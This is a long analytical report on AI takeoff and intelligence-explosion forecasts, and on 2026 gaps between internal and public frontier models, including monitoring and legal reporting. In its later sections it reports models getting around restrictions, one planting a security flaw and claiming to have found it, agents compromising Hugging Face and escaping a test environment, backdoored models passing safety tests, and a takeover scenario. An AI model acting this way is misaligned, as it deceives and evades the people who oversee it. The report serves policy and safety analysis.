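Davidson's main forecast was about *takeoff*, the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to their work within a year. His full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by how much people earn from doing it.

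He expected AI to take over AI research before most other work. AI would therefore already be doing more than 20% of that research when takeoff began, and would be improving unusually fast from the start. His forecast was longer when he measured from the point where AI could do 20% of AI research to the point where it could do all of it, because that period included the slower early stage.

| Takeoff takes less than | Counting tasks in the whole economy | Counting tasks in AI research |
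|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

In his simulations, AI's help with research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. That is more than the 1.3 or 1.8 he started from, because the speed-up grows as AI takes over more tasks.

Davidson said these probabilities were still changing and weren't robust. The probabilities depend heavily on how much computing power it takes to train an AI that can do everything. His median was 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms. With a median of 10³¹ instead, the chance of a takeoff in under a year rose from 25% to 40%.

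### What happens if AI does all the research

Once AI can do every research task, Amdahl's law no longer sets a limit, and the pace of progress depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which speeds up the search for further improvements. But researchers use up the easy ideas. For example, they can remove duplicated text from a training dataset only once, and the next gain of the same size will probably take more work.

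Davidson later joined Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare the two forces with a single number, *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research ever done in the field) doubles.

If *r* is 2, doubling the total research doubles efficiency twice. One doubling of efficiency then requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41. In general, the factor is 2^(1/*r*), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. After each doubling, the same chips can also run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling therefore takes

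2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is above 1, the intervals shrink and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, they grow and progress slows down.

Suppose the first doubling takes eight months. Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about that often between 2012 and 2023. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, and with *r* = 0.7 it takes about 35% more.

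| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second | 10.8 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Third | 14.5 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 19.5 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Total time for a 16-fold gain | 53 months | 32 months | 20 months |

If the pattern for *r* = 2 continued forever, the intervals would add up to only 27 months, at which point efficiency would become infinite. That can't happen, so *r* has to fall eventually. A *software intelligence explosion* is the period before it falls, when AI progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

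The first doubling could take much less than eight months, because a company that switched from human researchers to AI would have many more researchers. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they suggest that the first doubling might take perhaps one month. With that start, even *r* = 0.7 would bring a roughly 30-fold improvement within a year, before progress slowed. They estimate very roughly that the pace of progress at the time, including growth in hardware, was 64-fold a year. With *r* = 3, the next three doublings would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

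The model makes several strong assumptions:

- AI can do every part of the research, including choosing what to study.
- The company has enough computing power to test the extra ideas.
- Ten AI researchers achieve as much in a month as one does in ten months.
- Each improvement is ready to use as soon as AI finds it, with no wait for a new training run.
- *r* stays the same as software improves.

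In their model, Eth and Davidson also treat better AI as equivalent to more AI. If a new version of an AI system does twice as much for research as the old one, they count that as one doubling, as if the company had twice as many copies of the old version.

### Estimates of *r*

Shulman made a similar argument about chips in his 2023 interview, using figures from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), an economics paper on research productivity. Over the period it covered, computing power per dollar rose about a millionfold, while the research effort behind each year's progress rose 18-fold. Some people read this as evidence that progress will run out, since each advance takes more people than the last.

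Shulman drew the opposite conclusion for when AI does the work. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, and an 18-fold rise is a little over four, so each doubling of research effort came with nearly five doublings of computing power. If chips could run AI engineers, the millionfold gain would supply far more labour than the 18-fold increase that was needed. He thought the ratio had since fallen somewhat as chips approached physical limits, and that the argument would fail if progress needed some other input that AI couldn't supply.

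For software, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on Epoch AI's estimates of *r* in several fields.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Epoch AI estimated *r* for image recognition using the number of people publishing in the field as its measure of research effort, and plausible values range from 0.8 to 2.4. *r* may be higher for language models. Tadepalli cites an estimate of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

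Eth and Davidson then raise the estimates because the data mostly cover training efficiency. The data leave out gains from later steps, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, and from abilities that earlier systems lacked. Eth and Davidson think each of these two sources might double *r*, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had a growing supply of chips when the historical gains were made. These judgement calls change the estimates by as much as the fields differ from one another. The final range includes both acceleration and slowdown.

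In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden expect full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on *r*, which they estimate is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At that median, each doubling would take 11% less time than the last. In the first year, an initial eightfold jump would matter more than this gradual acceleration.

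### Three feedback loops

AI can also improve itself through hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops:

- **Software:** AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods.
- **Chip technology:** AI designs better chips, which run more AI once a factory has made them.
- **Chip production:** AI and robots build more factories and equipment, so that the world has more chips of any given design.

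Chips have had a higher *r* than software. Eth and Davidson estimate it at about 7 historically and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. These figures may be too high because they include gains that came from larger factories and more experienced workers rather than from research. Each cycle of the chip feedback loop is also slow because companies still have to manufacture and test every new design.

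The production loop is probably slower still, since it requires constructing buildings and making extremely precise machines. But it doesn't depend on new ideas, so it could continue after chip designs and algorithms stop improving.

The loops also strengthen each other. A company that automates its research won't stop buying chips, so Eth and Davidson think some kind of intelligence explosion is more likely than one through software alone. Researchers focus on the software loop because it could happen fastest and rules based on counting chips would miss it.

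### Can AI labour replace computing power?

Experiments need chips, so a million AI researchers sharing a thousand people's chips may spend most of their time waiting. This is the strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion, because in the model above labour can grow without limit while the number of chips stays fixed.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution again, this time between labour and computing power. If it is below 1, progress has a maximum speed no matter how much labour a company adds. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this speed on the assumption that labour and computing power start out equally important:

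| Elasticity | Maximum speed of software progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no maximum |

Epoch AI argued that an explosion in AI progress might be short-lived, citing an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between workers and machines in American factories. At that value, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would make software progress only about six times as fast, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

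In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying far more chips per employee, while the ratio should hardly change at a company that needs both in fixed proportions.

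The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor was 2.58, which means the two are very good substitutes. When the price of computing power halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much of it per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, counting experiments close in size to the largest models instead of raw computing power. Researchers may need experiments of this size, and the largest models have grown so much that each such experiment has become more expensive even though each operation has become cheaper. With this input, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

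Under the first result, an explosion requires only that *r* is above 1. Under the second, it requires ideas to get *easier* to find as the field advances, in which case human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, are too few to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments is therefore an assumption, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data but doesn't account for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments.

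An elasticity of exactly 1 is a middle case. One example is Greenblatt's rule of thumb that research speed grows with the 0.55 power of labour. Under this rule, doubling the number of AI researchers makes research only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, so it takes 1.41/1.46 as long, or about 3% less time instead of 29% less. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's table are below that, so a moderate dependence on chips could prevent an explosion.

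### Replies to the objection

Forethought first replies that evidence from factories is a poor guide. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to machines changed by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. Factory data also cover only increases in the number of workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well.

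A second reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality. This helps only if small experiments are informative, which they often are. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

But small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Similarly, the method Anthropic's agents developed looked good in small experiments but barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.

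Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of possible near-full-size experiments has fallen. If such experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view. It is weaker evidence about progress with a fixed stock of chips, because researchers' total computing power rose enormously over the same decade and may have made up for having fewer of these experiments.

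AI could also get more out of each experiment by finding bugs before a run starts, stopping the run as soon as the result is clear, and comparing it carefully with every earlier one. For this reason, Forethought considers a maximum speed of less than 10 times implausible and has some doubts about anything below 30. It therefore thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. This opinion is based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and no one has measured the maximum.

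Within that range, the exact elasticity matters little at first. With 100 times as much labour and the same chips, research would go 6 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 10 times as fast at 1. With 100,000 times as much labour, it would go 20 times as fast at 0.83 and 316 times as fast at 1. A shortage of chips might therefore allow a large initial speed-up and still stop an explosion later.

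### Does progress depend on larger training runs?

Computing power may also matter because some algorithms help more the larger the model is, an effect that the growth models mostly leave out. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating this trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

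A company that keeps enlarging its training runs would thus appear to make rapid software progress even if it invented nothing new, because an old idea would bring larger gains each year. These gains would stop if the company stopped adding chips. Estimates of *r* based on past data would count gains from larger training runs as progress made by researchers.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The experiments used small models, and reaching 10²³ operations meant extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude. Models also kept improving over the past year without much growth in the computing power used to train them, as Kaplan reported for Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks improved training data explain this better than scale does.

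Estimates of *r* may also be too low. Many assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's best guess is now about ten times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. If research effort grew as fast as before, the higher figure would roughly double *r*. On balance, Epoch AI considers an explosion less likely than it did before examining the evidence, but it doesn't think a shortage of computing power rules one out.

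Improvements in data might also run into limits. Some object that companies can't keep increasing the amount of training data. Forethought replies that an explosion in AI progress wouldn't depend on more data, because software progress includes learning the same things from less. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show how easily AI can make such gains. Developers have spent billions of dollars on better data, much of it on outside suppliers, and AI would have to replace that work too.

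### Training time

Even if AI found improvements instantly, companies might have to wait months to train each new model. Eth and Davidson respond that companies could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. If a method makes training 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut training time to a third and still have a 10-fold gain to put toward a better model.

Suppose each run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before. However many runs there are, together they take less than

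length of the first run / (1 − *k*)

If the first run takes two months, the limit is 20 months when *k* is 0.9 and 8 months when *k* is 0.75. Using a simple model, Davidson estimated that retraining would make the path from fully automated research to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. Fine-tuning and better prompts could also bring gains between runs.

Training time therefore looks more like a delay than a barrier, as long as nothing else takes a fixed amount of time. If every new model also needed two weeks of safety testing, ten generations would take at least 20 weeks, no matter how fast training became.

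### Research judgement

The growth model counts labour in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The agents that did poorly at inventing training methods had a similar problem, since more attempts didn't make up for bad choices about what to try.

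If people keep making those choices, the limits of partial automation still apply. Automating everything else could bring a large one-time speed-up, but further progress in AI would add little until AI could also do some of the remaining tasks.

Better judgement could also speed up research a lot, partly by reducing the number of experiments needed. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that AIs with excellent judgement would add much more than the same number of average ones, even with no extra chips.

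### Physical limits

There is a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. The size of the speedup depends on how far away that limit is when AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson use the human brain as a rough comparison. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs around 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. In early 2025, the largest training runs were approaching 100 times that number, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

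Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train. Training could then become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and perhaps more after that. That 10,000-fold gain is a little over 13 doublings, which would take almost nine years at a steady eight months each, but about 27 months with *r* = 2. The comparison with human learning assumes that estimates of the brain's computing power are roughly right and that AI can find a way to learn as efficiently as people do. It is not evidence that *r* would stay above 1 all the way there.

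### Forecasts and a model from 2026

The published forecasts describe events of very different sizes.

| Source | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Software progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware after AI automates all AI research | 30% to 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden | An explosion fits more than 3 years of AI progress into less than one | about 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden | An explosion fits more than 10 years of AI progress into less than one | about 20% |
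| Forethought | Effective compute for training rises 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware | 10% to 40% |
| Epoch AI | Software becomes 100,000 times as efficient in a year | about 15% |

The forecasts in the first two rows can both be right even though one gives a higher probability, because a large initial jump could compress three years of progress into one without any further acceleration. The last two rows describe almost the same event, and their forecasts are closer than the argument over computing power might suggest.

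In October 2026, Tadepalli published a model that does not assume AI has already automated all the research. It separates two kinds of progress that *r* combines. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work each chip gets done on those tasks. People remain the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, while improving capability alone spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. An explosion requires a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

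For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The return is the ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale:

ln 2.5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.07 (from unrounded rates)

This is barely above the threshold. At that value, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the last.

Tadepalli measured capability using METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributed just under half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to larger training runs. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold. But real research may contain more long, vague tasks than METR's tests do, in which case the return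 would be lower.

Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible values for each input. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. He combined four estimates of that rate, which range from 9% to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest covers only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training.

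The model covers only AI's labour and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it doesn't address the main objection to an explosion. It also treats better-than-human judgement as an ordinary gain in efficiency, which may understate its importance. Tadepalli's main data on efficiency end in November 2025, so they cover almost none of the period when, according to METR, Anthropic's progress accelerated.

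## How far ahead of the public are internal systems, and what can outsiders see?

In the two cases from 2026 that outsiders can roughly date, the public got a comparable model between one and four months after the developer's own staff. At that year's pace of progress, this delay meant the internal model could complete tasks about 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as the public model could. If AI research speeds up, the same delay will mean a larger lead. Outsiders know about unreleased models mainly from what developers choose to publish. California, New York and the EU require some reporting on internal use, but mostly to officials. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI publish under conditions agreed with the companies.

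### Release gaps since 2025

Anthropic has published the clearest starting date, 24 February 2026, when its staff got the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Selected partners got the model in April, for cyber defence only. The general public instead got Fable 5, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic found the model behind Fable 5 modestly stronger than Mythos Preview in tests of autonomous work, so the 105 days from staff access to public release are a fair estimate of how long the public waited for the same ability. The wait continued after June for work that Fable 5's filters block, such as building frontier AI models.

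Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. It therefore restricted some internal use as well. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic had restored worldwide access by 1 July. Counting to that date, the gap was 127 days.

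The date when OpenAI began using GPT-6 Astra internally must be inferred. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reported on 1 August that OpenAI had used an internal version of Astra to solve ten problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI gave the model to selected organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Internal use therefore began at least 33 days before this limited release.

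The gap between internal use and public release may have been closer to six weeks. In a later post, Willison (2026) guessed that OpenAI's employees got Astra in late July, because that was when the median researcher's daily use of agents began climbing from about $150 to about $600. The guess is plausible, but researchers running more agents at once on an older model could also have caused the rise.

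OpenAI's mathematics models are harder still to date, because an announcement gives only the latest possible date for first internal use. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted in August 2025 that OpenAI had a model with gold-medal results in the leading mathematics competition and would not release it for months. Three more announcements followed in 2026:

- In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems.
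- In May, an internal model disproved a central conjecture in geometry connected with a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes in MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026).
- In September, OpenAI told reporters that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI had not yet published the proof, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*.

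Italics in the table mark inferred dates.

| Model | Staff had it | Selected outsiders had it | Public had it | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as the similar Fable 5 | 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | *by 1 August 2026, perhaps late July* | 3 September 2026 | *within days of 3 September* | *at least 33 days, perhaps six weeks* |
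| OpenAI's competition model | *by August 2025* | unknown | *months later at the earliest* | unknown |
| OpenAI's First Proof model | *by 20 February 2026* | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| OpenAI's Erdős model | *by May 2026* | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | *by September 2026* | unknown | unknown | unknown |

OpenAI described the last three only as internal models, so each could be an early version of something it later sold or an experiment it never intended to sell.

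The public can learn from results like these that a stronger model exists, but the developer chooses which results to show. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of Astra's ten solutions. Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without success. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra solved ten problems out of twelve or ten out of a thousand.

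A model's release date also doesn't show how much outsiders can afford to use it. The Navier–Stokes result took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for one agent running nonstop. Few customers could have paid for this even if the model had been public.

### From months to ability

One way to express a release gap as a difference in ability is through METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If horizons double at a steady rate, the internal model's lead over the public one is

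lead = 2^(release gap / doubling time)

Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months. In 2025, AI Frontiers used seven months, the usual estimate then. The last column shows what would happen if the current doubling time halved.

| Release gap | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
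| 3.5 months (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |

With a two-month gap and a four-month doubling time, an internal model can do half of all 14-hour tasks when the best public model can do half of all 10-hour tasks. A six-month gap, the time OpenAI spent preparing GPT-4, would now give a lead of 2.8 times. If progress doubled in speed, a developer that wanted to keep its lead at 1.4 times would have to release its models after one month instead of two, halving the time for testing.

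Capability rises in jumps as new models arrive, so the formula gives only an average lead. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, each with twice the horizon of the last, and releases each one two months after finishing it. Its staff would have a model with twice the horizon of the public's for two months, then the same model as the public for the next two. The geometric mean of 2 and 1 is about 1.4, which matches the table, but the lead is never 1.4 times. Outsiders who compare internal and public models just after a release would conclude that there is no gap.

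A developer's lead over the public isn't necessarily a lead over its rivals, who also have unreleased models. A model with twice the time horizon also doesn't make its developer's researchers twice as productive.

### What a long gap could hide

Most people judge AI by the systems they can try. If the strongest systems stay internal for long, governments, employers and security teams will prepare for abilities that are already out of date. AI Frontiers described this as a particular problem for policymakers, who could not see what internal models could do or check how well companies protected those models.

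Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, demonstrated Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington before its release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra*. But a demonstration is a poor substitute for access, because the company chooses the audience and the tasks.

A long gap could also concentrate power. A model that can do research, find security flaws and plan at length is useful for much more than building the next model, and only people inside one company would have it. At a lead of 1.4 times, the advantage is modest. It would be much larger if the model could do nearly all AI research and its developer kept it internal for a year.

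A small group of users may also miss a system's faults. Anthropic's monitoring of staff use found that Mythos Preview, mostly in early versions, tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test of 5,000 responses would have a 61% chance of containing no example (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Clearly dishonest behaviour was rarer, at under 0.0002%. In some of these cases, staff had asked the model to find security flaws in software, and it planted a flaw and presented it as one it had found. At a rate of one in 500,000, testers would need about 1.5 million responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

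Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't known how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to staff. It said this was partly because it had limited the 24-hour check to a few people, who couldn't reproduce the variety of work that the wider staff would bring. Likewise, after public release, millions of customers will find behaviour that a few thousand employees don't.

If an unreleased model helps train its successor, a fault can spread before anyone notices. For example, if a model grades training answers and slightly prefers confident ones, the next model will learn to sound confident, and it may then grade answers for the one after it. AI Frontiers cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers built models that passed safety tests and misbehaved only under a specific trigger. The researchers planted the fault deliberately, so the experiment shows that tests can miss a fault,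 but not how often one arises by accident.

### Reasons to wait

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Criminals could have used it for attacks as easily as software companies could for repairs. Anthropic gave it first to companies that maintain important software, which gave them a lead of about two months before the public got Fable 5. The previous summer, AI Frontiers had recommended using a release gap this way and called it an "adaptation buffer".

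Developers also use the time before release to change the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests from people trying to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that invited models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task, Sol without its usual safeguards did so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't say how much of these large improvements came from the delay. It later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

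A developer can release a model sooner by using cruder safeguards, which also block some of its customers' harmless requests. Anthropic designed Fable 5's filters to catch as much as possible so that it could launch the model more quickly, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first.

Security is a weaker reason to wait than it first appears, because keeping a model internal stops outsiders from copying it through its answers but not from stealing its weights. AI Frontiers argues that withheld models are an especially attractive target, because a foreign government that steals only released models will always be months behind. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for instance by stealing the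 weights, though it doesn't think such states are currently prioritizing this.

### The argument against delaying only the release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, makes the opposite case. It warns that an AI system, or a small group using one, might eventually take control from everyone else. In a simplified scenario, a company uses an AI internally to build a stronger AI, then releases the stronger one, which is able to take over.

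Safety tests before release happen after the internal AI has done the research that produced the stronger one and has already shaped its goals. If those goals are bad, the stronger AI may be able to behave well in tests. Its usefulness will also create pressure to release it, and if the company refuses, someone may steal it. The essay concludes that it is better to intervene before the first AI starts doing research.

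Delaying the release of today's models does nothing about that, and it deprives the public of experience with AI and of useful tools, including tools for safety research. Giving access to a few partners preserves only a small part of these benefits. The essay therefore recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. It would have companies release models that could automate most or all of AI research *before* using them for that research.

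The essay takes the main objections seriously:

- **Misuse:** A delay probably reduces the danger from criminals and terrorists in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because defenders also need the models and society learns from gradual releases.
- **Help for rivals:** Other developers could use a released model in their own research, which would speed up the whole field. The essay calls this plausibly the largest cost of early release.
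- **Precedent:** A company or government that gets used to delaying releases may later find it easier to delay internal use.

It concludes that early release is still better on balance, and that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it. This conclusion depends on the view that Mythos Preview posed no significant risk of a *global* catastrophe. That may be right, but a wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks would still do serious harm, and a few months of repairs before release could prevent some of it.

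Filters such as Fable 5's are one answer to the worry about rivals, but they undo part of the benefit. If the public can't use a model for AI research, it can't see how good the model is at AI research, which, according to the essay, is the most important ability for people to know about.

The essay's central claim, that release is the wrong place to intervene, seems stronger than its view of Mythos Preview. But the claim applies mainly to future systems that do most of the research themselves, and METR found that Anthropic's models could not yet do the most important parts alone.

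### OpenAI's summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted both internal work and release after a serious security incident. In July, agents it was testing compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face attack.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments, and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Smaller projects then resumed under stricter rules, but one large training run for future versions of Astra didn't restart until 28 August.

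Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security standards, which included isolated test environments, encrypted weights and monitoring of all the model's actions as an agent. It also began requiring new models of this class to pass alignment tests and go through a period of limited use before most staff got access to them as coding agents.

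OpenAI published an unusual measurement showing that, in the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

These figures are enough to work out roughly how the chips were divided. If *A* is Astra's original allocation and *B* is everyone else's, then

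0.172 × *B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

so *B* is about 2.9 times *A*. Out of every 100 chips, Astra-class work had about 25 before the restrictions and 10 afterwards, while other models went from about 75 to 87. The total fell only to about 98. In terms of chips in use, the restrictions cost about 2%.

The loss to research was probably larger, because teams presumably had good reason to use those chips for Astra. If the 13 or so reassigned chips did work worth half as much as before, the 100 chips would produce about 91 chips' worth of research, a loss of 9%. OpenAI didn't estimate the value of the substitute work, so the true loss could be higher or lower.

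The other drawback is delay. If the large training run stopped on 20 July, it lost 39 days. If time horizons double every four months, delaying everything that followed by 39 days would make the time horizons of OpenAI's models about 20% shorter on any given date than they would otherwise have been. This is close to the worst case, since researchers kept working and could prepare other improvements during the delay.

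OpenAI concludes that when a company restricts one use of computing power, that power goes to other uses. A rule that limits a single model may do little to slow a developer down, because its chips and researchers will move to the next-best project. This is good news for people who want safety without losing much research, but it also means that a pause intended to slow AI progress has to cover most of what the company does.

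The safeguards also turned out to be too weak. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported on 26 September that agents had again broken out of a secure test environment the previous weekend, and that OpenAI had paused training for a second time. The August figures are for safeguards that failed within weeks, so adequate ones may require more resources.

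### What the law requires for internal use

Most legal duties begin when a developer releases a model. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest rules are for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Before releasing such a model, these developers must publish a report on its catastrophic risks, their evaluations and any involvement of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such rules slow release without restricting internal use, so they could widen the gap between internal and public systems.

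California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. But the state's public-records law exempts the assessments from disclosure, so outsiders won't see them unless the company publishes them.

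Filing summaries every three months is slow at the current pace. If staff start using a model the day after the company files a summary, officials might not hear about it for three months, and by then the frontier has moved by a factor of 1.7. Astra's entire release gap could have fallen between two summaries.

SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold may leave a larger gap. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, so the law's duties for frontier models wouldn't apply to them, whether the company used them internally or sold them.

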